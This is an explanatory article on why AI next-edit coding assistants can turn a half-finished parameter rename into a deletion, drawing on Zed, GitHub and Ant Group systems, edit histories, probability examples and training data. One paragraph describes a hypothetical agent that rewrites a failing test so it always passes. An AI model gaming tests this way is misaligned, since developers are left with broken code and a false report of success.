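# Why AI coding assistants accept edits that fit the latest change but not the developer's intent

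## How does an assistant propose an edit, and what counts as misreading the developer?

An AI coding assistant uses a language model, a program trained to predict text, to write or change source code. Early assistants mostly completed the line at the cursor. Current ones also propose changes to existing code, rate changes that other models have made, and sometimes edit a whole project by themselves. For much of this work, the assistant has to guess what the developer is trying to do. The guess can be wrong even when the resulting code looks tidy, and a wrong guess is especially easy to accept when the edit follows sensibly from the developer's last change but defeats the purpose of that change.

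A small Python function is enough to show it. The function fetches a web page and takes a parameter, `timeout`, which its body uses three times:

```python
def fetch(url, timeout):
    conn = connect(url, timeout)
    conn.send_request(timeout)
    return conn.read(timeout)
```

The developer wants to rename the parameter to `deadline`. The first step is to delete the old name from the top line in order to type the new one. For a moment the file reads:

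```python
def fetch(url, ):
    conn = connect(url, timeout)
    conn.send_request(timeout)
    return conn.read(timeout)
```

At that moment the assistant offers to delete the three remaining uses and clear away the stray comma. One press of the Tab key would give:

```python
def fetch(url):
    conn = connect(url)
    conn.send_request()
    return conn.read()
```

The developer wanted this:

```python
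def fetch(url, deadline):
    conn = connect(url, deadline)
    conn.send_request(deadline)
    return conn.read(deadline)
```

The suggestion looks reasonable. The top line no longer defines `timeout`, but the body still uses it, and Python normally stops with an error when it reaches an undefined name. Deleting the three uses removes the inconsistency. If `connect`, `send_request` and `read` all have default time limits, the shortened function runs, but the caller can no longer set the limit, which is what the developer was working on.

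The developer's *intent* is the change they are trying to make to the program, whether or not anyone has stated it. Here the intent is a rename. An edit is *locally coherent* if it follows plausibly from the most recent change and the nearby code. The deletion is locally coherent but contrary to the intent. "Misreading" the developer is shorthand for this mismatch and implies nothing about what happens inside the model.

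### What a diff records

Assistants learn of recent changes mainly through diffs. A diff is a record of a change as lines or words removed and added. In the usual notation a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one, so the developer's first step looks like this:

```diff
-def fetch(url, timeout):
+def fetch(url, ):
     conn = connect(url, timeout)
     conn.send_request(timeout)
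     return conn.read(timeout)
```

A developer who really was removing the parameter could produce the same diff. The diff compares two states of the file, and neither contains the word the developer is about to type.

An assistant usually receives several diffs in order, and this *edit history* is its evidence of what the developer is doing. GitHub Next's *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions*, an early description from GitHub's research group, presents the history as the main improvement over ordinary completion, which works from a single snapshot of the code. The page also describes odd behavior in the prototype, which deleted a line and later added it back on the way to a fairly good result. A model's deletion, like a developer's, can therefore be a temporary step in a larger change.

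A *next edit suggestion* is a change that the editor predicts from recent edits and proposes without being asked. The developer can accept it with one key. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) frames this as a research task in which a model predicts where the next edit will fall and what it will contain, given the current code and the edit history but no written instruction. The paper lists renaming identifiers among the changes such a system should handle. GitHub similarly describes the model behind its Copilot assistant as having to infer intent from local context without explicit prompts. This is convenient because the developer does not have to explain anything, but it is also risky because the model has only indirect evidence of what the developer intends.

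### From keystroke to suggestion

The source code of Zed, a code editor, is public, so we can follow the deleted `timeout` through each step. Zed's default model from March 2026 was Zeta2, which is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A revision, Zeta2.1, replaced it in May.

*How We Built Zeta2*, by Zed's edit prediction lead, Kunkle (2026), describes a model that runs on every keystroke. In practice, Zed's source code spaces requests for the same file at least 300 milliseconds apart and keeps no more than two of them pending. If a developer pauses briefly to read and then deletes a word, the deletion would normally trigger a request at once.

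The editor then assembles the edit history. A record of individual keystrokes would be long and uninformative, so the code merges an edit into the previous one if they lie within eight lines of each other, and it keeps six of these merged changes. It also splits the newest change at the developer's last pause of a second or more. In the rename, if the developer types the new name straight after the deletion, the two merge into a single diff that replaces `timeout` with `d`, then `de`, and so on. If the developer stops for two seconds to think of a name, the deletion stays in the history as a separate change. In both cases, the request triggered by the deletion includes the deletion but none of `deadline`. Zed's *How We Developed Zeta2* explains that the model needed this finer division so that its input showed what the developer was doing right now, partly because earlier versions tended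 to undo fresh typing.

The next input is the code itself. The editor takes the text around the cursor and gets the definitions of nearby names from the language server, a program that finds where each symbol is defined and used. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* explains that a model given only the code next to the cursor has to guess at anything that depends on types or functions defined elsewhere. Kunkle also lists error messages as a possible input, though Zed includes them in only some experiments.

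Zed's *zeta_prompt.rs*, the file that assembles the model's input, limits that input to 4,096 tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. The file counts three bytes to a token, so the limit is roughly 12,000 characters. The input includes the *editable region*, the stretch of code around the cursor that the model may rewrite. For Zeta2, this region can hold up to 350 tokens, or about a thousand characters. The model also receives up to 150 tokens of surrounding code that it may not change. The file's general routine adds the code at the cursor first, then the edit history, starting from the newest change, and then related files in whatever room remains. All four lines of `fetch` fit inside the editable region, so one suggestion can change them all.

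Zed's *Zeta 2*, the page that accompanies the published model, shows the full layout of the model's input. The code after the region to be rewritten comes first, followed by excerpts from related files, the recent diffs and the code before the region. The region itself comes last, in its current state, with a marker at each end and another at the cursor. The model outputs a new version of that region.

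When Zed (2025) announced the first Zeta model, it gave two reasons for having the model rewrite a whole region even to change one word. Most coding models learn to fill a gap between a given beginning and a given end, which does not allow for edits elsewhere. Also, in Zed's experience, models were poor at producing small, precise edits but good at rewriting larger pieces of code. In the example, the model needs no separate command for deletion because it can rewrite the region without the three uses. Zeta2.1 also works by rewriting, but it rewrites only the code around the change, which according to Zed's *Zeta2.1* cut the average output from about 270 tokens to about 90.

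The editor compares the new text with the old and displays the difference. Zed's user documentation, *Edit Prediction*, describes a default "eager" mode, in which suggestions appear in the text as the developer types, and a "subtle" mode, in which they appear only while the developer holds down a key. Tab accepts a suggestion in eager mode unless a menu of ordinary completions is open. Other keys accept it one word or one line at a time, and Escape dismisses it.

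When a developer accepts a suggestion, Zed's prompt code adds the change to the edit history under a comment that the user accepted a prediction. If the developer presses Tab on the wrong deletion, that deletion becomes part of the evidence for the next suggestion.

### One model for the place and another for the change

Zeta2 rewrites a region near the cursor. But the next edit is often somewhere else, so some systems use a separate model to predict its location. *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which serves more than 20,000 developers at the Chinese company Ant Group. Its location model uses the current code and the edit history to predict where the next edit will be, and the developer can press Tab to jump there. The edit model then uses the same inputs and the chosen location to write the new code, which the developer can accept by pressing Tab again.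 Each accepted change updates the history and starts another round.

The two models read diffs in a format that numbers every line, changed or unchanged, so that the location model has specific lines to choose from. The system also merges overlapping edits before adding them to the history because, Chen and colleagues argue, a model trained on fragments of edits would suggest fragments.

Their own example shows the design at its best. A developer adds a field called `aria-label`, a text label for screen readers, to the shared definition of a button. The system proposes the matching change in one button component, then leads the developer to the next component and then to the places where the program uses the buttons. This works because the first edit contains almost everything the later edits need. The half-finished rename doesn't include the new name, which the later edits would need.

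If the same system were given the deleted `timeout`, its location model would probably choose the first use of `timeout` in the body. That would be correct, because both a rename and a removal continue there. The mistake would come from the edit model, which has to write something at that spot before the word `deadline` exists anywhere in the file. A good location score is therefore weak evidence that a system has interpreted the change correctly. Zeta2 can offer all three deletions at once, whereas a system that goes place by place may offer them one after another, with each accepted deletion making the next look better justified.

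GitHub Copilot has moved to a similar split. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a location model trained to search the whole file, while the existing model still writes the edit. Its first example is a renamed function whose calls must all be updated. It also describes an unwelcome suggestion to jump elsewhere, which appears when the developer is halfway through typing a variable name.

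### What the model does not receive

The most important thing missing from a next edit model's input is the developer's plan. The plan may exist in a task description, in a message to a colleague, or only in the developer's head, and the input normally includes none of these. It also leaves out most of the project, with only a few excerpts and definitions from what may be thousands of files.

Whether the assistant gets the rename right can depend on what context happens to be available. If the developer renamed `timeout` to `deadline` in a neighbouring function a minute ago, the edit history may still contain that change, which makes another rename the natural reading. If the earlier rename was ten changes back, it has dropped out of the history. The definition of `connect` might show that its second parameter is already named `deadline`. That would be a strong hint, provided that the language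 server supplies the definition and the prompt has room for it.

The obvious remedy is to send more context to a larger model, but the main obstacle is speed. A suggestion is little use if it arrives after the developer has typed the next few words. In 2025, Zed set a target of under 200 milliseconds for the median suggestion and under 500 for nine in ten. Its Zeta2.1 model now takes 136 and 350, fast enough for a suggestion to appear before the developer types the first letter of `deadline`. Ant Group's system averages 250 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues chose a 4-billion-parameter model for it because they judged 8-billion-parameter models too slow for their setting. GitHub trained its own model after finding that the largest general models were accurate but too slow for the editor, while small ones were fast but gave poor suggestions. It later shortened the prompt, since requests go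 out many times a minute and every extra token adds processing to each one. GitHub reports that this did not reduce quality.

A longer edit history can make predictions less accurate. Chen and colleagues tested models that predict where the next edit belongs, giving them between one and nine past edits. With three, the model found the right place for 72.6% of the edits that moved elsewhere and correctly predicted no move in 89.4% of the cases that called for none. With five, the figures fell to 67.2% and 79.5%. They attribute the drop to irrelevant older edits. A single past edit did about as well as three at finding the next place (73.2%) but was worse at predicting no move (85.8%). The pattern was less regular for writing the change itself, which Chen and colleagues suggest may benefit from a longer history. Shortening the history can therefore improve accuracy as well as save time, but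 it will sometimes remove the edit that would have explained the current one.

### Proposing, judging and acting

A language model, instead of a person, can also decide whether to accept an edit. A *judge model* rates or approves edits made by another model. When GitHub trained Copilot's suggestions, it used a large reasoning model to grade each one against written criteria, which allowed training on code where the developer's real next edit was unknown. Zed tested the first Zeta by writing expectations in plain English and having Claude, Anthropic's model, check the output against them. One expectation was that a half-written sorting function would go on to sort the parts on both sides of its dividing point. Lu and colleagues could not easily run the edited code, so they used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge alongside three measures based on matching text.

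An *agent* is an assistant that carries out a task by reading files, editing them and running commands. The developer describes a goal in words, and the agent makes many edits that the developer didn't individually request. Lu and colleagues contrast this with next edit prediction, which is faster and works in smaller steps but has no description of the goal. The agent has better evidence of the overall intent, but each edit can take effect without anyone looking at it first.

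"Accept" therefore covers a model's approval as well as a developer's keypress. A judge that gives a good grade to the deletion of `timeout` has accepted it, and an agent that writes the deletion into the file has accepted its own proposal. Unlike the judge and the agent, the developer knows what the change was for.

### Misreadings and other faults

Many bad edits don't involve misreading the developer. A useful test for misreading is whether the same edit would have been right for a developer who had made the same visible changes with a different aim. The deletion of `timeout` meets this test, because a developer who was removing the parameter would have wanted it.

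An ordinary bug fails this test because no sensible aim would make the result correct. Suppose the assistant renames the first two uses to `deadline` but leaves `conn.read(timeout)` as it was. It has attempted the right change and made it badly. Inventing a function is a different sort of error. If the assistant writes `conn.set_deadline(deadline)` and connections have no such method, it is wrong about what the library contains. Other edits do not follow from the code around them. Zed's first model, working on a small piece of a larger file, sometimes made random deletions or insertions unrelated to what the user was doing. Those deletions may look like the `timeout` case on the screen, but they were not locally coherent, so a developer would be more likely to notice them.

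Deliberately gaming a test is even further from misreading the developer. Suppose an agent is told to fix `fetch` so that a failing test of its time limit passes, and it rewrites the test to pass no matter what the function does. The request was clear enough, but the agent's edit satisfies the check instead of the request. Deleting `timeout`, by contrast, would serve a request that the developer never made.

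A misreading can also cause a bug elsewhere in the program. Once `fetch` has lost its second parameter, any code that still passes one will fail. But the absence of failures doesn't show that the edit matched the developer's intent. If every caller passes only the address, perhaps because the developer has not yet updated them, nothing fails even though the edit is wrong.

A suggestion can differ from the developer's next keystrokes without being a misreading. Zed's team examined the cases in which Zeta2 differed most from the larger model that had supplied its training answers, and found that most of the predictions were reasonable but went in another direction. Once the developer has typed `deadline`, a suggestion that renames only the first use is incomplete but matches the intent. Kunkle also warns that a prediction can look wrong afterwards only because the developer changed their mind.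 A suggestion should therefore be judged against what the developer intended when it appeared. If the developer sets out to rename `timeout` and the assistant suggests removing it from `fetch`, the suggestion is a misreading even if the developer decides a minute later that `fetch` doesn't need the parameter and the finished file matches the suggestion exactly.

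## Why can a half-finished rename look like a deletion?

A diff has no symbol for a rename. Once the developer has typed the new name, the change to the top line of `fetch` reads:

```diff
-def fetch(url, timeout):
+def fetch(url, deadline):
```

This edit looks like a rename because `deadline` replaces the old name. Without `deadline`, the edit only removes a name, which is also how a real deletion starts.

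*Neural Networks for Modeling Source Code Edits* (Zhao, Bieber and colleagues, 2019), an early Google study of predicting edits from earlier ones, represents each edit as a position in the code paired with either text to insert there or the symbol DELETE. A rename therefore takes at least two edits, one to delete the old name and one to insert the new one. If a model has to make a prediction between the two, the only part of the rename it has received is the DELETE.

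The deletion fits other plans too. The developer may be about to replace `timeout` with an object that holds several settings, or may have cut the word to paste it in front of `url`. Each plan requires different changes to the body of the function, except that moving the parameter requires none.

The current code alone would fit even more plans. Someone who wrote the body first and is now adding the missing parameter would also have `def fetch(url, ):` on the screen, and the natural suggestion would be to insert `timeout`. The edit history rules this out because it shows that the developer just deleted that word. Zhao and colleagues describe two developers whose files are identical after two edits, with two arguments in the definition of a function `foo` but only one in a call to it. One developer has been adding an argument and should change the call next, while the other has been removing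 one and should change the definition. The edit history distinguishes adding from removing because the earlier edits differ, but it can't distinguish renaming from removing in the same way when both start with the same edit.

Even after a new name appears, it can be unclear whether the developer is renaming the old variable. In a forum post titled *Enhance Copilot++ to handle symbol renaming*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked its makers to run the editor's own rename command whenever the assistant detected a changed name. The user added that this might be hard, because a developer who changes a name may be referring to a different variable instead. If the developer changes `timeout` to `limit` inside the call to `connect`, either reading is possible. A rename is much more plausible if the change is on the top line, where the function defines its parameters.

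### What merging hides

The order of edits helps only if the history preserves it. Suppose the developer replaces `timeout` with `limit`, then deletes `limit` to try another name. A single diff across both edits shows only the removal of `timeout`, as if the developer had just deleted the word. A history that kept the edits separate would show `timeout` becoming `limit` and then `limit` disappearing, which is strong evidence that the developer wants some name in that position.

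Merging can also hide which change is newest, because a diff lists changes by position in the file, not by time. If the developer renamed something near the bottom of the file five minutes ago and has just deleted `timeout` near the top, a single diff lists the deletion first and doesn't show that it is the change in progress. Zed contrasts its newer, finer history with "a compressed blob" of the last ten minutes of work.

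Zed can keep such steps apart by splitting edits at the last pause. In *Separate accepted edit predictions in edit history*, Syvokon, Kunkle and Brunsfeld revised a test that types "How are you?!" on an empty line with a pause along the way. The split turns one diff into two. With the abandoned `limit`, it would preserve the evidence of a rename if the developer paused before deleting the word.

The same revision began to label accepted suggestions, which the code had previously marked as the developer's own edits. The label matters because a deletion someone made by hand is better evidence of what they want than one they accepted. But when the developer moves to another part of the file, the code can merge an older accepted suggestion with a nearby manual edit, and it labels the combined diff as manual. The history can then show an accepted deletion as the developer's own work.

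Besides diffs, Zed's editor logs the last 16 actions in a project, with the time and place of each, and classes them as inserting or deleting a character, inserting or deleting a selection, or moving the cursor. Selecting `timeout` and deleting it leaves one entry, while backspacing over it leaves seven, though the diff is the same. Zeta2's input format has no place for this log, so the model works from the diffs alone.

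A more detailed edit history does not always help the model. Augment Code's *The AI research behind Next Edit* (2025) describes developers who copy a block, paste it elsewhere and rewrite most of it, or who undo and redo changes while trying out alternatives. Very fine diffs of this work can distract the model with noise, while very coarse ones make it hard to tell newer changes from older ones. Augment Code, which makes coding assistants, presents this as engineering experience and gives no figures. However, it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that predictions of the next location got worse when the history included more old edits.

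No rule for where one edit ends and the next begins is obviously correct. *GRACE* (Gupta, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate problem and assumes it has been solved. One rule it mentions counts everything between two versions that parse, meaning they are grammatically valid code, as a single edit. This would not help with `fetch`. Python allows a comma after the last parameter, so `def fetch(url, ):` parses, and the rule would treat the half-finished rename as a complete edit.

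### Predicting edits from learned sequences

Zhang, Bajpai and colleagues (2022) built an older system, *Overwatch*, using recordings of 12 professional developers writing C#, where a parameter needs both a type and a name. They saved every version of a file that parsed and looked for recurring sequences of edits in those versions. The training recordings came to about 250 hours.

Overwatch turned similar sequences of edits into a pattern with blanks, plus rules that connect the blanks. In one pattern, a developer adds a property (a named value) to a class, then adds a parameter to the constructor, the routine that sets up new objects. The parameter has the same type as the property and a lower-case version of its name. Finally, the developer assigns the parameter to the property. When a developer's recent edits match the beginning of a pattern, Overwatch fills in the blanks and suggests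 the next step.

The learned patterns included both kinds of edit involved in the `timeout` problem, renaming and deletion. In one pattern, a developer renames a method in its definition and then in the calls to it. In another, the developer deletes a parameter and then the matching argument from each call. In Zhang and colleagues' example of the second pattern, the developer removes `flush`, the last parameter of a method called `Write`, and the pattern then removes the argument `f` from the calls.

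Overwatch has to copy the new name from the developer's first edit before it can rename the calls. It can delete the arguments without any new text. Zhang and colleagues found that their ranking step threw out every pattern with a blank that no rule could fill, because those patterns' predictions were never exactly right. For example, when a developer copies a property and then renames the copy, a person can easily predict that the name will change, but Overwatch could not predict the new name, so it dropped the pattern. Selecting for exact predictions therefore favours deletions over changes that need a new name.

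C# syntax prevented some of this confusion, because a parameter with a type and no name doesn't parse. If a developer deleted only the name, Overwatch would have no new version to record until they typed another. If they also deleted the type and the comma, the remaining code would parse and match the start of the deletion pattern, even if they meant to type a replacement.

Developers also departed from patterns they seemed to be following. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a developer adds a `float` property `Cost` to a class called `Metric`. The pattern predicts a constructor parameter `float cost` and then the line `Cost = cost`. The developer instead writes `int val` and `Cost = Math.Abs(val)`, which stores the value without its sign. The developer could press Escape to ignore the suggestion. Overwatch could also have learned a broader pattern that covered this developer along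 with the others, but only by dropping the rules about names and types, and without those rules it could not have predicted what to write.

In the final test, 78% of Overwatch's suggestions exactly matched a later version of the file because the system used only patterns that met a minimum accuracy. Without that minimum, 40% of suggestions matched, but the system made almost three times as many correct ones. The results come from a small group at one company, so the exact rates may not carry over to other developers.

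Language models soon replaced such patterns. Unlike Overwatch, a language model can always fill the blank with some name, but it may have no good basis for choosing one over another.

### The likelier intention and the likeliest edit

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that when developers delete a parameter's name, 60% of them are renaming the parameter and 40% are removing it. A removal leads to one edit, which deletes the three uses of `timeout`. A rename could use any of ten equally likely names, such as `deadline`, `limit` or `max_wait`.

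Each particular rename then has a probability of 0.6 / 10 = 0.06, while the deletion has 0.4. Deletion is therefore the most likely single edit, even though the developer is more likely to have intended a rename.

The code contains one more clue, the comma after `url`. A developer who is renaming the parameter still needs that comma, whereas one who is removing it will often delete the comma too. Suppose the comma is still there in 95% of half-finished renames and 20% of half-finished removals. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing that evidence and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

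```
rename:    0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57      0.57 / 0.65 ≈ 0.88
removal:   0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08      0.08 / 0.65 ≈ 0.12
```

| Possible next edit | Ignoring the comma | Using the comma |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the three uses | 0.40 | 0.123 |
| Rename to one particular name | 0.06 | 0.088 |
| Rename to any of the ten names | 0.60 | 0.877 |

Rename is now about seven times as likely as removal, but its probability is split across ten possible edits. Each has a probability of about 0.088, which is less than the 0.123 for deletion. A model that outputs its single most likely edit would therefore delete the three uses and be wrong about 88% of the time, even if it had weighed the evidence about the developer's intention perfectly.

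Whether the deletion is the most likely edit depends on how many names are plausible. With seven equally likely names, each would have a probability of about 0.125, slightly higher than the deletion's, but with eight or more, the deletion would be most likely. In practice some names are likelier than others, and a name that accounted for more than about 14% of renames would be more likely than the deletion.

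An editor that shows its best suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of being right would avoid the error, since no suggestion here reaches 25%. But the threshold depends on accurate probabilities. A model that ignored the comma would still give the deletion a 40% chance, and the editor would show it.

How a model generates text can affect which mistake it makes. Language models write one token at a time, and a common method, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely next token. After `def fetch(url`, a removal continues with a closing bracket and a rename with a comma. The comma is more likely, so the model writes it and then has to pick one of the ten names, more or less arbitrarily, with a 9% chance of being right. A real model might instead restore `timeout`, the name that the surrounding code supports best. The calculation therefore shows that the deletion can be the most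 likely choice when a system compares whole edits, but not that every model will suggest it. It also shows that no concrete suggestion is likely to be right at this point.

Zhao and colleagues also used greedy decoding, and measured a model's confidence by the probability of everything it had written up to the end of the word. In the example, the arbitrary name would have a confidence of 0.088, which would reveal the problem. On real code, their best model was right more often when it was more confident, and they suggested using confidence to decide when an editor should offer an edit.

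### What more context can settle

Better context removes some of this uncertainty. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a developer changes `Exception` to `SerializationException` on line 250 of a C# file, then moves to the top, where the program lists the libraries it uses. Given only the current code, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly predicted that the developer would add a library, but not which one. When also given the earlier edit, it chose the right library. `SerializationException` was in the file both times, about 250 lines away, but the edit history showed that it was relevant.

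Giving Codex relevant earlier edits raised its accuracy by 17 and 30 percentage points on two sets of test edits. The gains were 7 and 10 points for CodeT5, a much smaller model that Gupta and colleagues trained for the task. Both models received the place to edit and past edits chosen by simple rules. An assistant in an editor has to find both itself, so it may gain less.

An earlier rename in a neighbouring function would help with `timeout` in the same way. Suppose it raises the chance that the new name is `deadline`, given that the developer is renaming, from 10% to 70%. Even if the probabilities of rename and removal stay at 0.88 and 0.12, the edit that renames the uses to `deadline` has a probability of about 0.61. The correct edit is then also the most likely one, and it is well above a 25% threshold. A model that still suggested the deletion would be failing to use evidence in its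 input.

Other uncertainty would remain with any model. Even if it were certain that the developer was renaming the parameter, an assistant choosing among ten equally likely names would have only a 10% chance of being right. It could find the new name if the developer had already written `deadline` somewhere it had access to, but not if the developer was still thinking of a name. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their example of a developer adding an argument to `foo`. A model can predict with fair confidence that the developer will insert something into the call without being able to predict the value.

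Zhao and colleagues allowed for this when they tested their models on artificial data. The models had to continue a series of edits to a string of letters, such as adding a B after every A. In the harder versions, the letters changed from one series to the next, so no model could know the rule at the start. The researchers therefore let the models see enough edits to reveal the rule before scoring any predictions. They made no such allowance for real code, where their best model correctly predicted 61% of edits, counted in fragments of words. The other 39% must include both the model's mistakes and edits that nobody could have predicted at that point, and the score doesn't separate them.

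Zed partly allowed for this when it tested Zeta2 by comparing each of its outputs with three answers from the larger model instead of one. But three answers could cover at most three of the ten possible names. If all three deleted `timeout`, a deletion by Zeta2 would score well.

The uncertainty about `timeout` usually lasts only a few seconds. If the developer types `d`, removal becomes very unlikely and most of the ten names are ruled out. If the developer instead moves the cursor down to the first use of `timeout` without typing anything, removal becomes more likely. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 5% of developers who are renaming the parameter would do this, compared with 60% of those who are removing it. The probability of removal then rises from 0.12 to about 0.63, and deleting the remaining uses becomes a sensible suggestion.

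## How does training teach a model to undo or delete work in progress?

A model can learn what a half-finished rename looks like only if its training data includes examples, and the most plentiful source of training data rarely includes any. Programmers save their work in *commits*, which record the changes from one saved state of a project to the next, and send batches of commits to colleagues for review as *pull requests*. Huge numbers of both are public, but hardly anyone commits a function while its parameter has no name.

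### Training on finished changes

Suppose a researcher turns two commits into training examples by replaying them one line at a time. One commit renames `timeout` to `deadline` on four lines, and the other removes `timeout` from four lines. A commit records only how each line looked before and after the change, so in the replayed rename, `deadline` replaces `timeout` in a single step. The first line loses `timeout` without gaining a new name only in the replayed removal, where the next step is to delete another use. A model trained this way would have no evidence that deleting a name without replacing it can be the start of a rename.

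Replaying a commit also requires the order of its edits, which the commit doesn't record. *Coeditor* (2023), which predicts further edits from earlier ones, learned from the commits of 1,550 Python projects. Its developers had to guess the order of changes within each commit, so they sorted the changes by position in the file and by which files import which. Under that rule, the top line of `fetch` always changes before the body, even if the programmer edited the body first. *EditFlow* (2026) uses a language model to infer the order in which a person would have made the edits. No existing data recorded that order, so two of the researchers labelled pairs of edits by hand.

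For simplicity, Lu and colleagues treated the changes in a commit as already in chronological order. They also kept only commits that add code without deleting any, to make the task easier to define. Their filters reduced 154,019 commits to 3,211 training examples, which contain little about what a developer does after deleting something.

GitHub first trained a next edit model on its own internal pull requests, and GitHub reports that the model was too cautious. It tended to avoid editing unfinished code or the line the developer was typing, and it often suggested nothing. It did worse than a general language model with no special training.

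GitHub's model did nothing, which is the opposite of deleting someone's work. This is slightly odd, because GitHub also complains that pull requests contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone, and one would expect a model trained on such data to edit too often. I think the lack of half-typed lines in the data mattered more, because the model had never learned how to edit them. When code is unlike its training data, a model may do nothing, as GitHub's did, or it may apply the nearest pattern it has learned, which after a bare deletion is to remove more code.

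GitHub then recorded the editing sessions of internal volunteers. These recordings include the order of events, as well as the abandoned edits and half-done rewrites that pull requests lack. A small set of carefully chosen recordings produced better models than a larger, less curated set, and the first model trained on the recordings outperformed the general models.

Zed took a similar approach. It began with commits and had a language model invent a plausible sequence of edits for each one, but found the sequences "still too clean", without the typos, second thoughts and self-corrections of real work. It kept these examples for testing and trained instead on recordings from users who had opted in, limited to open-source projects. Zed trained Zeta2 on nearly 100,000 examples, compared with about 500 hand-picked ones for the first Zeta.

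### Copying the teacher's habits

A model trained on recordings of real work doesn't necessarily learn what the developer did next. Zed records the code, the recent edits and the cursor position at the moment of a request, and gives them to a large model, the teacher. It then trains Zeta2, the student, to reproduce the teacher's prediction rather than what the developer wrote next. This method is called *distillation*. In April 2026, the teacher was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

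This method produces a student fast enough for an editor, and it avoids using the developer's later code as the answer, which is unreliable because people change their minds. But in the `fetch` example, the student is never trained to predict the word `deadline`. If the teacher responds to the missing parameter by deleting its three uses, training teaches the student to delete them too.

Zed had a closely related problem early on. After developers typed a few characters, its model would suggest deleting them as if they were accidental. Zed traced these suggestions, called *reversals*, to the teacher model, Sonnet. Sonnet was poor at inferring what the developer was doing and taking only the next step. Instead, it tried to improve the whole region, cleaning up messy code and removing anything that looked like a typo.

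Even a capable model can delete unfinished code, because a half-typed word can be identical to a typo. If the model has to return a complete new version of a region, removing a fragment that makes no sense as code is an easy way to return something tidy. The student then learned to do the same. A better student would not have helped, because Zed scores students partly by how closely their output matches the teacher's. The base model it chose for Zeta2 scored 80.61 on this measure, against 78.36 for the old one, so it was better at copying the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes.

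Zed's main remedy was to rewrite the teacher's instructions. The code change *ep: Update teacher prompt to reduce edit reversals* added a rule against undoing the user's recent edits and let the teacher answer that no edit was needed. *Zed 编辑预测 Teacher 提示词设计* (乔, 2026), a Chinese walkthrough of the instructions, reproduces a later, longer version. In that version, the teacher must not restore text that the developer deleted or delete text that the developer added. It must never assume that a deletion was a mistake, because the developer may be in the middle of a rewrite. If a prediction would bring the code closer to its state before the developer's edit, the teacher should suggest nothing.

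The rules come with worked examples. In one, the developer has shortened the path `/tmp/crashdb` to `/tmp/cr`. The right answer is no edit, because completing the path would restore the deleted letters. In another, the developer has typed `epr` directly in front of an existing line. The right answer is to complete it to `eprintln!`, a command that prints an error message, even though `epr` looks like a typo.

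Zed combined the new instructions with the finer edit history described earlier and with an automatic check that sends the teacher model's reversals back for repair. Zed doesn't report how much each measure helped, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the new instructions.

These rules handle reversals much better than the half-finished rename. The test forbids putting `timeout` back on the top line because that would bring the code closer to its earlier state, but it allows deleting the other three uses because that takes the code further away. The opening lines of the prompt file, *teacher.md*, even instruct the teacher to identify incomplete refactoring (restructuring of existing code) and make the remaining edits, which the deletion appears to do. Another rule favors making no edit when the developer's changes have left the code looking broken, although it mainly warns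 against repairing the code by reverting it. A teacher could follow the whole prompt and still delete the three uses.

The prompt also favours a substantial guess that the developer might reject over a tiny, safe one. When the developer has typed only `fn`, the keyword that begins a function in Rust, the example answer is an invented function called `handle_submit`. In `fetch`, that preference might lead the teacher to invent a parameter name. The name would probably be wrong, but adding one would be the right kind of edit.

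The rule against undoing edits protects what the developer typed, but the model may still change text from a prediction the developer accepted. If the editor merges an accepted deletion with nearby typing and labels the result as manual, as Zed's code sometimes does, the rule protects a mistaken deletion as if it were deliberate.

### Learning to leave the code alone

General models need training to suggest nothing when no edit is needed. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 4 on predicting where the next edit would fall. It predicted the right place for 67.0% of the edits that moved elsewhere, but when the developer was staying put or had finished, it correctly predicted no move only 9.6% of the time. When asked to write the edit, it correctly left the code unchanged in 14.7% of the cases that called for no change. A company that distils from such a model will have to correct its tendency to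 suggest unneeded edits.

The usual correction is the *no-edit example*, a training example in which the right output is to suggest nothing. Chen and colleagues varied the share of these examples in the training data for their edit-writing model:

| Share of no-edit examples | Exactly right when an edit was due | Correctly silent when none was due |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.1% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 20.9% | 91.4% |
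| 30% | 20.1% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 20.3% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 19.1% | 95.1% |
| 60% | 17.3% | 96.5% |

With a larger share of no-edit examples, the model missed some correct edits, and they settled on 20%. The content of these examples probably matters as much as their number. A thousand examples of finished, correct functions teach a model to leave finished functions alone, but that doesn't help it with unfinished code such as `def fetch(url, ):`.

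Chen and colleagues made some of their do-nothing examples from recordings in which the developer moved on to something unrelated. A language model compared each edit with the edits before it, and if the new edit didn't follow from them, the researchers relabelled the example so that the right answer was to do nothing. This is a sensible way to avoid teaching false connections, but it may not catch the rename from `timeout` to `deadline`. Typing the new name is obviously related to deleting the old one, so the filter could well keep it as an edit to predict, even though nobody could have predicted the word `deadline`.

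The long-distance model in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's editor, was trained on unbalanced data. Duvvur and colleagues built the data by replaying recorded sessions and turning each cursor movement into an example. Staying on a line involves no such movement, which probably explains why the data contained far more jumps than non-jumps. When coworkers tried the model, it suggested jumps too often, and even suggestions that pointed in the right direction were distracting.

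The team added examples in which the right action was to stay on the current line, including some with partly typed names. After retraining, the model got better at both jumping to the right place and staying put. This is more encouraging than the trade-off in the table, and suggests that the earlier model lacked a particular kind of example, not just general caution.

The long-distance model still wasn't selective enough. In a trial with real users, developers wrote 23% more code through next edit suggestions with the model than without it, but they rejected the distant suggestions more often than the ordinary ones. Duvvur and colleagues then added *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own predictions and training strengthens those that score well. The score depended on how close the predicted jump was to where the developer's cursor later went, and unnecessary or badly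 timed jumps lost points. The revised model again raised the amount of code written through suggestions, and it lowered the rejection rate.

The next cursor movement is a useful signal for a half-finished rename because it helps distinguish a rename from a removal. A model scored on this signal may learn when a jump is premature, but the score doesn't measure what the model should write after the jump.

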